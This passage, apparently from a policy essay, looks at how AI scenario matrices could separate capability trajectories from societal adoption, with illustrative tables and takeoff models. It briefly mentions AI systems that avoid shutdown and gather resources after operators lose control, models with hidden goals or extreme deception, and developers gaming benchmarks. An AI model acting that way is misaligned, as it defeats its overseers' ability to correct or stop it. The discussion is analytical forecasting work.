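AI uses the same amount of electricity in both, but it makes clean energy much cheaper in only one of them. The other two scenarios, AI Flop and Climate-aligned AI, form a similar pair, with electricity use at 3.2% in each. The inputs to the four scenarios therefore look like a grid, with AI's energy use on one axis and its help with clean technology on the other. Electricity use captures only the first of these differences, although it is an appealing metric because it is physical, easy to add up and closely tied to compute.

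A second preprint, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, suggests that it may leave out more than half. Its scenarios differ in whether digital technology supports or undermines climate goals. The risks from how people use digital tools and AI in transport and buildings were about five times as large as those from data centres and other infrastructure. For example, if self-driving cars encourage people to travel more, the extra journeys could matter more than the power the AI consumes. That effect depends on city planning and fuel prices, which belong in a storyline.

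### Several signals or one metric?

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue against relying on a single measure, writing that "triangulation across multiple imperfect signals matters more than any single, definitive metric". They recommend that governments track time horizons, results on benchmarks that developers can't see in advance, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Each of these can be misleading, but they are unlikely all to be misleading in the same way. For example, a developer can more easily train a model to do well on a public test than change what its engineers say about how much AI helps them.

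They also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. If AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or had largely automated more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any scenario that assumes slow progress. The first of these may happen soon. At the tenfold yearly growth that Faisal reports, a horizon of one working week would grow to three in about six months.

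The recommendation is persuasive for Sarma and colleagues' purpose, which is to track AI as it develops. When two signals conflict, an analyst learns something and can investigate why. Climate scientists similarly monitor sea level, ocean heat and ice as well as temperature.

Labelling a scenario is a different task because separate teams have to agree on which row of the matrix they are working in, which is difficult when signals disagree. If one team studied jobs in a world with a one-month software horizon, and another studied cyberattacks in a world where AI had automated half of AI research, nobody could combine their results without first deciding whether the two worlds were the same.

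## What would be gained by separating AI's technical path from society's?

If AI researchers agreed on a few technical trajectories, economists, security analysts and energy modellers could all study the same ones. Each study now makes its own assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and often mixes them with assumptions about how people will use it. A scenario matrix would separate the two, with AI's capabilities in the rows and how people use them in the columns.

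### Nine illustrative futures

The following example is illustrative and all its inputs are made up. It estimates how much of the work in one economy AI does in 2035:

share of work done by AI = share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks for which employers use it

The three technical trajectories are slow, steady and fast. By 2035, AI can do 30%, 60% or 90% of tasks. The three societal storylines differ in adoption:

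- In the wary society, employers are fully liable for AI's mistakes and the professions defend their licences, so employers use AI for 20% of the tasks it can do.
- In the mixed society, large companies use AI widely but small firms and public services mostly do not, and adoption reaches 40%.
- In the eager society, competition is fierce and people trust the systems, and adoption reaches 70%.

| Technical trajectory | Wary (20%) | Mixed (40%) | Eager (70%) | Row average |
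|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (30% of tasks) | 6% | 12% | 21% | 13% |
| Steady (60%) | 12% | 24% | 42% | 26% |
| Fast (90%) | 18% | 36% | 63% | 39% |
| **Column average** | 12% | 24% | 42% | 26% |

In the steady row, the technology is the same, but AI does 12% of the work in one society and 42% in another. The UK government describes a similar contrast in words, using two scenarios in which AI is equally capable.

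The table also shows how much of the spread comes from each axis. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 290 across the nine cells. The row averages have a variance of 113 and the column averages have a variance of 152, and the remaining 25 comes from how the two axes combine. Technology therefore accounts for 39% of the spread, society for 52%, and their combination for 9%.

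That last 9% arises because society's choices have a larger effect when AI is more capable. Moving from the wary society to the eager one adds 15 percentage points in the slow row and 45 in the fast row. A government deciding how to regulate AI at work would want to know that its decision could have three times the effect if progress is fast.

These percentages apply only to the chosen scenarios. If the trajectories reached 50%, 60% and 70% of tasks instead, technology would account for only 7% of the spread and society for 91%. Claiming that "half of the outcome is up to us" therefore means little unless the rows and columns cover similarly plausible ranges. The formula also assumes that adoption does not change what AI can do.

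### Real studies that come close

Economists already use a similar formula. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI could raise incomes in OECD and G20 countries over ten years. For each sector of each economy, they multiplied three numbers: the productivity gain on a task when someone uses AI, the share of tasks that AI can help with, and the rise in the share of firms using it. They set the productivity gain at 30%, the average from experiments with tasks such as coding and customer service. In a hypothetical sector where AI can help with half the tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, over the decade. They then used a model of world trade to estimate how these gains would affect incomes.

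Their three main scenarios vary both the technology and its adoption:

| Scenario | What AI can do | Speed of adoption | Extra income growth per person in OECD countries (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | As in 2023 | Slow, like electricity | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| A2 | More than in 2023 | Medium, like computers and the internet | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| A3 | Same as A2 | Fast, like mobile phones | 0.2 to 1.2 |

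Only adoption speed changes between A2 and A3, so faster adoption explains the whole increase, which averages about 50%. Both capability and adoption speed change between A1 and A2, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The scenarios cover three of the six possible combinations of two capability levels and three adoption speeds. Adding a scenario with the more capable AI and slow adoption would be enough to separate the two effects.

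Filippucci and colleagues separated the causes of differences in how much countries gain from AI. Some economies gain more because they have large finance and technology sectors, where AI can help with more tasks, and others because their firms adopt AI faster. Adoption mattered more for labour productivity, and governments can also influence it more easily.

Ye and colleagues filled more of a grid by combining two futures for AI with several climate policies. They calculated how much consumption people would permanently lose to the extra warming that AI causes and to the cost of preventing it. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the best carbon tax reduces this loss from 1.59% to 0.28%. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, the same kind of policy reduces it from 23.24% to 0.99%. The reduction is about 1.3 percentage points in the first future and 22 in the second. As in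 the nine-cell example, society's choices matter most where AI is most powerful. This is partly because damage in their model rises faster than temperature, so another model might give a smaller contrast.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly calls for models that trace how capabilities affect society, with tests of which assumptions most affect the outcome. A grid is a simple way to run such a test because it varies one group of assumptions while holding the other fixed.

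### Studies that others can compare and reuse

Filippucci and colleagues report that published estimates of AI's boost to yearly productivity growth range from less than 0.1 to about 0.6 percentage points. A finance minister can't tell from those two figures alone whether economists disagree about the technology or about how firms will use it.

The reasons estimates differ are easier to find when studies share a technical input. Filippucci and colleagues identified the tasks that AI can speed up from other researchers' ratings for an American database of occupations. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, used the same ratings. Much of the gap between their results must therefore come from later steps, such as estimating how many of those tasks firms will find worth giving to AI. If researchers stated each study's row and column, readers could trace other disagreements in the same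 way.

A shared method also makes it easier to add countries. The earlier OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* extended the approach from the United States to the rest of the G7. Filippucci and colleagues then applied it across the OECD and G20. They needed new figures on each country's industries and AI adoption, but did not have to rate the tasks again.

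A technical trajectory would need more detail than "60% of tasks by 2035" to be useful to many fields. Its designers could publish, for each year, the tasks AI can do, how reliably it does them, what an hour of its work costs and how much electricity it uses. A labour economist could then match the tasks to occupations, an energy modeller could use the electricity figures, and a security analyst could use the entries on hacking. None of them would need to pay experts to time hundreds of tasks, as METR does.

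Separating AI's technical path from society's would save time because technical researchers could replace an outdated trajectory without anyone having to rewrite the social storylines. Climate modellers worked in parallel because their simulations were slow and expensive, so they needed an early start. AI forecasts are quicker to make, but they often go out of date before a careful study of schools or labour markets is finished. In the nine-cell example, if AI overtook the slow trajectory, a team would lose three cells but could still use the other six. A team that had studied only slow progress in a wary society would have to start again.

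Climate researchers have recommended updating the numbers in their scenarios at least every five years while keeping the narratives longer. AI trajectories would probably need an update every year, since the OECD's lowest trajectory was out of date before it was published.

Researchers could also sort existing work into a matrix before anyone agrees on new scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues intended the climate matrix partly for this purpose. Sorting AI studies would show which combinations many researchers have covered and which nobody has, such as very capable AI in a society that hardly uses it.

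### Where should the line go?

The nine-cell example separates what AI can do from how much people use it. The line could also go earlier, at the inputs to AI, or later, at its deployment:

| Position of the line | What the rows measure | What moves into the storyline |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, chips or spending | How well developers turn compute into abilities, and everything below |
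| Capability | Tasks AI can do, at a stated reliability and cost | Laws, wages, trust, access and the organisation of work |
| Deployment | Work AI actually does | Who gains and loses from that work, and how governments respond |

If the line between the technical path and society's is drawn at inputs such as compute, the storyline has to cover a lot of engineering, such as the quality of algorithms and how developers divide their compute. An economist given a row labelled 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP can't start until someone works out what those systems can do. Drawing the line at inputs suits studies of chip supply or compute limits, because governments can measure and restrict inputs directly.

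If scenarios are grouped by deployment, an economist can use them at once, but two very different worlds may get the same label. In the nine-cell table, AI does 12% of the work both on the slow trajectory in the mixed society and on the steady trajectory in the wary society. Without better technology, employers could raise that share to at most 30% in the first world and 60% in the second. A court ruling or a change of government could therefore transform the second world's labour market within a few years, but a label that records only deployment leaves out this unused capability. The omission matters less for a study of electricity demand, which depends on the work AI does rather than the work it could do.

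A line at capability seems best for most research on society, because it leaves adoption, where governments and employers have many of their choices, in the storyline. But "can do" still has to be defined carefully. AI that does an hour of bookkeeping for $8 would be much cheaper than a bookkeeper in Zurich but might not be cheaper than one in Dhaka. If the rows counted only tasks that AI does more cheaply than people, local wages would affect the technical axis and the two cities would be in different rows. The trajectory should therefore give AI's cost in dollars and leave the comparison with wages to the storyline.

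Whichever quantity researchers use to label a trajectory, they can publish the other two alongside it. For example, a trajectory defined by capability could include an estimate of the compute required, and the finished scenario could report how much work AI does.

### Technology is already inside the SSPs

The SSPs, the five societies of the climate framework, do not separate technology from society. Technological development is rapid in SSP1 and SSP5, medium and uneven in SSP2, and slow in SSP3. In SSP4, the unequal world, it is rapid in high-tech economies and industries and slow elsewhere. These descriptions mostly concern energy technology. Fan, Wilson and colleagues found in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* that the narratives hardly mention digital technology, apart from a small reference in SSP5.

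Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that climate researchers need to bring AI into the SSP storylines. They think AI could affect every driver in the SSPs, change societies in ways that matter for climate policy, and quickly make the present scenarios obsolete. In Rylander (2024), *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Carlsen says researchers might give up on long-term scenarios because the uncertainty is too great, build flexible ones from a database of factors, or use AI to help write them.

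If AI is written into the storylines instead of being given its own axis, each society gets its own AI future. SSP5 might have very capable AI and SSP3 much weaker AI, and a researcher could not study very capable AI in SSP3's world of regional rivalry. This would be like keeping only the diagonal of the nine-cell table, with 6% in the wary society, 24% in the mixed one and 63% in the eager one. The range would be as wide as before, but nobody could tell how much of it came from the technology.

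Fan and colleagues, including Carlsen, applied the storyline approach to digital technology as a whole. They studied how a United Nations index of digital infrastructure, skills and online public services changed in 62 countries from 2003 to 2020. Income per person, research spending and population explained much of the pattern. The researchers used the SSPs' figures for these drivers to project each country's score to 2050. Scores were highest under SSP5 and lowest under SSP3. In the most unequal projection, 45% of the people in the 62 countries lived where digital transformation was relatively low.

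This approach works well for questions about who will have access to technology, since rich countries usually adopt it sooner. It works less well for questions about what the most advanced AI can do, which a few companies determine for everyone. A poor country's income may determine how many of its clinics use an AI system, but it has little effect on whether the system can read an X-ray.

Carlsen and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to scenarios that ignore AI, and adding a separate axis for AI would also address it. But researchers couldn't simply use the present SSPs as the columns. SSP5's income figures already include growth from rapid technological progress, so a study that added the gains from a fast AI trajectory could count some of that growth twice. Researchers would first have to estimate how much growth each SSP owes to technology like AI, or write new storylines that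 leave that growth out.

### AI policy as a third element

An AI matrix could keep AI policy out of its storylines and add it through shared AI policy assumptions, as the climate framework does with climate policy. For the climate version, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *The concept of shared climate policy assumptions*, describe three kinds of content: goals, the measures for reaching them, and obstacles that limit those measures. An AI version might offer these illustrative sets:

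| | Existing laws | National rules | International limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | No limit, but large training runs bring reporting duties | Developers need a licence for the largest runs | Countries share a ceiling and inspect data centres |
| Release rules | Developers mostly decide | Outside testers check models before release | Countries agree which models must stay closed |
| Liability | Ordinary law on negligence and products | Strict liability for AI agents that act alone | Common rules for harm across borders |
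| Obstacles | Patchy enforcement | Developers move abroad | Some countries refuse to join |

Suppose the wary society's government protects employers from some lawsuits if they use certified AI systems, and this raises adoption from 20% to 30%. On the steady trajectory, AI's share of the work rises by 6 percentage points, from 12% to 18%. On the fast trajectory, it rises by 9 points, from 18% to 27%.

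If researchers classified AI policies by their main purpose, as they do climate policies, a privacy law that happens to restrict training data would belong in the storyline, while a stricter version aimed at AI developers would belong in the policy set. Export controls on chips are harder to classify because governments use them both to slow a rival's AI and to protect their own industries. Kriegler and colleagues accept that such cases need individual judgement, as long as each policy is assigned to only one category.

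Compute limits raise another problem because they also affect the rows. The climate framework has the same overlap, since an emissions target largely determines the forcing level. Kriegler and colleagues therefore distinguish a full set of policy assumptions, which includes the target, from a reduced set, which omits it and can vary within a single cell. For AI, a worldwide ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would belong in the full set. The reduced set would cover how countries divide the permitted training runs and who inspects the data centres. If the rows measure capability, the ceiling does not determine the row exactly, because algorithms may improve. The scenario writer would still have to check that developers could reach the chosen row within the limit.

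Energy researchers would also need policy assumptions about power supply. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* includes two scenarios in which AI uses the same amount of electricity in 2040. Fossil fuel plants directly supply 10% of that electricity in AI Race and 45% in Climate-misaligned AI. A planning rule for data centres could account for much of that difference without changing what AI can do.

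A set of only existing laws is useful as a baseline. Kriegler and colleagues point out that a baseline without the laws already in force would differ from reality from the start. Researchers would still have to decide how to treat laws that have passed but not taken effect, and how long to assume present laws will last. This is especially hard in the United States, where Congress may override state AI laws.

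Some policies also do not fit some societies. Kriegler and colleagues note that a fragmented world could hardly run a global carbon market. Rival blocs that keep their data centres secret could hardly enforce a shared ceiling on compute either. Each storyline needs at least one policy set that suits it. Even three trajectories, three storylines and three policy sets would make 27 combinations, and most teams would study only a few. A team interested in liability, for example, could fix the storyline and compare two policy sets on all three trajectories, which takes six scenarios.

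## What would the separation hide?

The nine-cell example assumes that AI can do the same tasks in 2035 however much people use it. But how much people use AI affects how it develops. Customers' money pays for compute, AI systems help researchers build better ones, and accidents or lost jobs change what governments and the public will accept. If these effects are strong and fast, cells in the same row will describe different technology.

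### Revenue that pays for compute

People pay more for AI as it improves. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by a group of AI forecasters, reports that revenue at the leading developer has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Frontier models now gain about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth for frontier developers in general at about threefold a year, with Anthropic well above that.

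This revenue still pays for only part of the growth. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, AI companies' yearly revenues reached tens of billions of dollars, and single data centres they were building cost comparable amounts. Outside investors supply most of the difference. They see customers arriving and pay for chips that later customers are supposed to justify, so their money can arrive before the revenue does, and it can also stop early. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute can keep growing at its present pace until 2030, and names investor sentiment as one of the most likely reasons for that pace to change.

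Chip factories limit how quickly spending can increase compute. Epoch AI's economic modelling includes a steep penalty for rapid expansion, because producing many more chips in a short time raises the cost of each one. A surge in adoption this year would therefore increase compute mostly over the next few years.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The loop through better algorithms can be faster because it needs no new factories. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop must be to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their figures imply that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the capability index. They also assume, from past growth rates, that ten times the research effort yields ten times the efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if 15 extra points make research ten times as productive, or about 15% more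 productive per point.

The measured effect is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Even 9% is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' opinions of their own speed. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the effect is growing. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the coding speed-up reported in Anthropic's internal surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

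Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI had taken over AI research completely, software would progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating at first. That depends on how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, while Cunningham and colleagues use 1. A small difference in this poorly measured number therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down.

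Leaving the loop out of a trajectory omits a large effect even when the loop is well short of sustaining itself. If it needs 15% per point to sustain itself and has 9%, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on. The long-run total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original gain. If the true figure is half as high, the total is still about 1.4 times the original gain.

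The loop also depends on particular abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. Algorithms could improve ever faster while most office work changed slowly. Two worlds with the same overall score today could therefore have very different scores in a few years if AI is better at research in one of them.

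### Incidents, opposition and policy

Public reaction can slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. The industry may spend about $1 trillion in 2027 alone, so opposition has probably had little effect on total compute so far.

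Governments can change course within months. The Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone before Anthropic described Claude Mythos, a powerful model, in April 2026. By September, the administration's policy reactions to the model had led Cunningham and colleagues to give political barriers more weight. They add that if progress still depends on compute, even minor obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue, which would slow the next round of development.

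This loop can also work in AI's favour. In Augmented Growth, one of the UK government's five scenarios, GO-Science imagines dangerous incidents that lead developers to make AI safer and allied governments to cooperate. Better public services then win people's trust. In its Slow Burn scenario, by contrast, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations avoid it. A storyline can describe such reactions, but in a strict matrix they cannot change the row.

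### Faster than the climate

A feedback matters less if the metric changes little before the feedback takes effect. If atmospheric carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, its forcing grows by about 0.5 watts per square metre in a decade, just over a quarter of the gap between the 2.6-watt and 4.5-watt rows. If a social reaction took ten years to affect emissions, forcing would still be close to its starting level when the effect began.

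AI time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. If a scenario matrix had rows at one week, ten weeks and a hundred weeks, AI would move up one row a year at that rate. A reaction that took two years would be very quick for climate policy, but AI would have moved up two rows by the time it arrived. Revenue, research and policy can all respond within two years, so a decade-long scenario contains many rounds of response from each.

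### Five more years of the nine-cell example

Suppose that the nine-cell example continues from 2035 to 2040. In the wary society, employers still use AI for 20% of the tasks it can do, compared with 40% in the mixed society and 70% in the eager one. Each year, AI learns 5% of the tasks it could not do before, plus half a percentage point for every percentage point of the economy's work that it did that year, because this work brings in money and experience. These numbers are invented, like those in the original example.

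On the slow trajectory, AI can do 30% of tasks in 2035. In the eager society, it does 21% of the work, so it learns 5% + 10.5% = 15.5% of the remaining 70% of tasks. This adds about 11 percentage points, so AI can do 41% of all tasks in 2036. In the wary society, AI does only 6% of the work, so it learns 8% of the remaining tasks and can do 36% of all tasks in 2036.

The table shows the share of tasks that AI can do. The last column comes from the steady trajectory, for comparison.

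| Year | Slow, wary | Slow, mixed | Slow, eager | Steady, wary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 2036 | 36% | 38% | 41% | 64% |
| 2037 | 41% | 46% | 52% | 68% |
| 2038 | 46% | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| 2039 | 52% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| 2040 | 57% | 67% | 82% | 79% |

By 2040, the three "slow" worlds are 25 percentage points apart, whereas without the feedback AI would have reached 46% in all three. AI in the slow, eager world has also overtaken AI in the steady, wary world, which started with twice the capability.

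"The same trajectory" can now mean two things. Designers could fix the technology's underlying pace (here, the 5% and the half point) and let capability differ between societies. An economist who chose the slow row would then also have to choose a society to know what AI could do in 2040. Or designers could fix capability, for example by requiring AI to reach 67% by 2040 in every society. But the wary society uses AI so little that it would need easier research or another source of money to reach that level. Societies in the same row would then differ in research conditions or funding as well as adoption, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of adoption.

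The error would also affect the results. If the economist used 67% for all three societies, AI would do 47% of the work in the eager society in 2040, compared with 57% when the feedback is included.

How much this matters depends on the size of the society. If only Denmark is wary, the leading developers lose few customers, and Danes can buy much the same AI as everyone else. A study of Danish employment could therefore hold the row fixed with little error. But a storyline in which the United States, China and Europe all become wary would change the row.

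### Models that calculate technology and economy together

Some researchers avoid the problem by calculating AI progress and its consequences in one model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The model links technology to the economy through

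effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

for the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In a simple calculation, human investment raises effective compute about threefold a year, so the transition takes 8 years. Adding more bottlenecks lengthens it to 12. In the full model, AI also takes over part of the research and raises economic output, and the transition takes only 5 years.

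The difference between 12 and 5 years is what a separated trajectory could leave out. The direction of that difference is much more certain than the exact figures. When Davidson varied all the inputs, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that includes more economics and has a feedback loop. Investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. A user can add a limit on training runs or a tax on chips and see how the rest of the model changes.

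In *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes the decisions, investing to give people the most consumption over time. The model therefore has no rival developers, market power, wages or prices. It can show how a tax on chips delays automation, but it does not calculate whether an accident would lead a government to introduce such a tax.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI research in more detail and the economy in much less. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One way to estimate the date is to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives engineers. One of the forecasters expects an Automated Coder when the speed-up is roughly 20 times. If it is now 2 times, and the part above 1 doubles every five months, it reaches 20 times after about 21 months.

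METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to 8. Its central equation is

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))<sup>*α*</sup> × *C*<sup>*ζ*</sup> × *S*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

Here *S* is software efficiency and *S*′ is how fast it rises. *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much labour when *f* is 50% and ten times as much when *f* is 90%. The exponents *α* and *ζ* describe how much faster software improves with more labour and more compute, respectively, while *β* describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. As *C* × *S* grows, *f* rises, which makes *S* grow faster.

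That equation includes the research loop but not the other two. Labour and compute are inputs, and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 regardless of revenue or public opinion. A modeller who wanted to study the wary society would have to work out how much compute it would buy over time and enter those figures by hand.

| Model | Main inputs | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | Compute needed for automation, limits on human investment, returns to research | Software, hardware, training spending, GDP, share of tasks AI could automate |
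| GATE | Compute needed for automation, returns to research, costs of rapid expansion | Investment, compute, share of tasks automated, output, consumption |
| AI Futures Model | Compute and human labour over time, present speed-up from AI | Software efficiency, automation of coding and research, capability |

Effective compute is the obvious candidate for a common metric because all three models use it to connect research with capability, but that connection is partly the modellers' assumption. *GATE* acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute hides the difference between reducing the compute needed for an existing ability and creating a new one. The AI Futures Project now displays Epoch AI's capability index by default instead, partly because any definition of effective compute already relies on a measure of capability. It also calls the idea that one quantity of training compute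 determines capability "increasingly fraught".

The share of tasks that AI could automate would be more useful to an economist. But Davidson's model and *GATE* calculate this share, and it depends on earlier investment and output. Researchers could run such a model for several societies and then sort the runs by the share of tasks, much as climate researchers sort simulations by warming level. They could not choose the share first and then combine it with any society.

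Putting everything in one model also makes all the results depend on its weakest assumption. According to METR, changing just the AI Futures Model's parameter for how quickly time horizons accelerate could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Separate trajectories would at least show readers both possibilities.

### Equal capability and unequal danger

Even without feedback, a capability score leaves out much of what makes AI dangerous. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software. In one world, the developer first gives the model only to the companies that make the software, and they fix 950 flaws before criminals have anything similar. In another, the developer publishes the model's parameters on the first day, and the companies have fixed only 200 flaws when the attacks begin. Criminals can use 50 flaws in the first world and 800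 in the second, although the model has the same score in both.

GO-Science's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios differ in a similar way. They have the same capability score but different security scores. In Slow Burn, AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. In Open Frontier, attackers remove the safeguards from open models, and AI can run weeks-long hacking campaigns. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and avoid shutdown.

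GO-Science's two scenarios with a capability score of 3 differ mainly in who has power. Several American companies develop the leading systems in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy, only two American companies can afford the largest training runs, open models are about 18 months behind, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Both scenarios also score fairly well for security, so this difference would not show up in a capability score or in a measure of accidents and attacks.

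Ownership, access to models and the time defenders have to prepare can go into the storyline or the policy assumptions. Whether AI systems act as their developers intend is harder to place. It seems to belong in the row because it is a property of the technology, but a system with hidden goals can score as well on a programming test as one without them. Davidson acknowledges that the compute-centric model cannot directly predict when AI will become extremely good at deception, or whether it will kill people if its goals are wrong. A matrix would need a separate technical assumption about control, with at least two versions for the highest rows.

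Speed is another hazard that a score leaves out. A society that takes ten years to reach a given capability has more time to test systems, retrain workers and write laws than one that takes two. Cunningham and colleagues also expect rapid progress to turn small technical leads into large differences in power between companies or countries. A label that gives only the capability reached in 2035 would hide the speed of progress, although a full trajectory would show it.

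### When the metric becomes a target

Once people care about a score, developers have a reason to raise it by any means available. A country can misreport its emissions, but scientists can still measure the carbon dioxide in the air. An AI developer, however, can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, which changes the thing being measured. This pressure would grow if governments planned around a row of the matrix, or if investors paid more for a company that had reached it.

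Sarma and colleagues suggest tests that would be harder to prepare for, such as questions that change every month or private questions that few people can access. These would do more to protect the score than to make it useful for scenarios, because a matrix needs labels that different teams can check and reuse for years. A good secret test gives outsiders little to check and may need replacing often.

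Forecasts can also help bring about what they describe. An investor who reads that AI will probably reach the fast row may buy shares in the companies building it, and a government may subsidise chips to keep up. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limits of AI forecasting. Climate scenarios can change behaviour too, but companies don't raise money for steelworks by citing the high coal use in RCP8.5.

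A numbered axis can also make the results of human choices look physically determined. Once people have chosen how much to emit, physical laws determine the warming. No comparable law determines whether AI will do 60% of tasks in 2035, because that share depends on what companies invest, what governments permit and what researchers work on until then.

Forecasters have found it hard to keep the two apart. The AI Futures Project says it had not been very clear about whether its dates were predictions of what would happen or assumed the fastest technically feasible progress. Its supplementary material implied the first, while some of the forecasters were assuming the second. All its dates now assume the fastest feasible progress. The METR researcher behind the simpler model thinks any reasonable model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone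 deliberately slows it. A minister reading a row labelled only with a date and a number could easily miss the condition about deliberate slowing, which is the one governments control.

### Can better design limit the damage?

Climate researchers also leave out feedback by assuming in their scenarios that warming does no damage to the economy, yet they have learned a great deal from those scenarios. An axis therefore doesn't have to be perfectly independent to be useful, but the climate example supports an AI matrix only as far as the effects omitted in the two cases are similarly important. AI feedback is faster, and the revenue and research loops affect the capability used to label the rows.

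Designers can also remove combinations that make no sense, as GO-Science did when it reduced 32 possible scenarios to 13. They could remove a world in which everyone refuses to use AI, yet investors pay for ever larger data centres. But the remaining worlds can still drift apart, as those in the five-year example do even though all of them are believable. If the designers also removed every cell that had drifted from its label, they might be left with one society per row.

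A shorter horizon helps more. In the example, the three slow worlds are 5 percentage points apart after one year, 11 after two and 25 after five. A team studying the next two years could reasonably ignore the 11-point gap, especially as estimates of what AI can do today differ by more than that. Two years is too short for decisions about power stations or teacher training, and a longer study would need new trajectories as it went along.

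The most promising remedy is to publish each trajectory in several versions, each with its own social and political conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend such forecasts, which would show how progress changes with investment, strategy or diplomacy. Existing models could supply some of these forecasts. *GATE* can already include limits on training runs, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading developer's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce available compute.

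In the nine-cell example, this would mean up to nine technical trajectories instead of three, so the separation would save less work than intended. Most teams would not need all nine. A study of Danish employment could use any one version of each trajectory, as long as it used the same version for its comparisons. A study of a worldwide ceiling on training runs would need a trajectory calculated with the ceiling in place.
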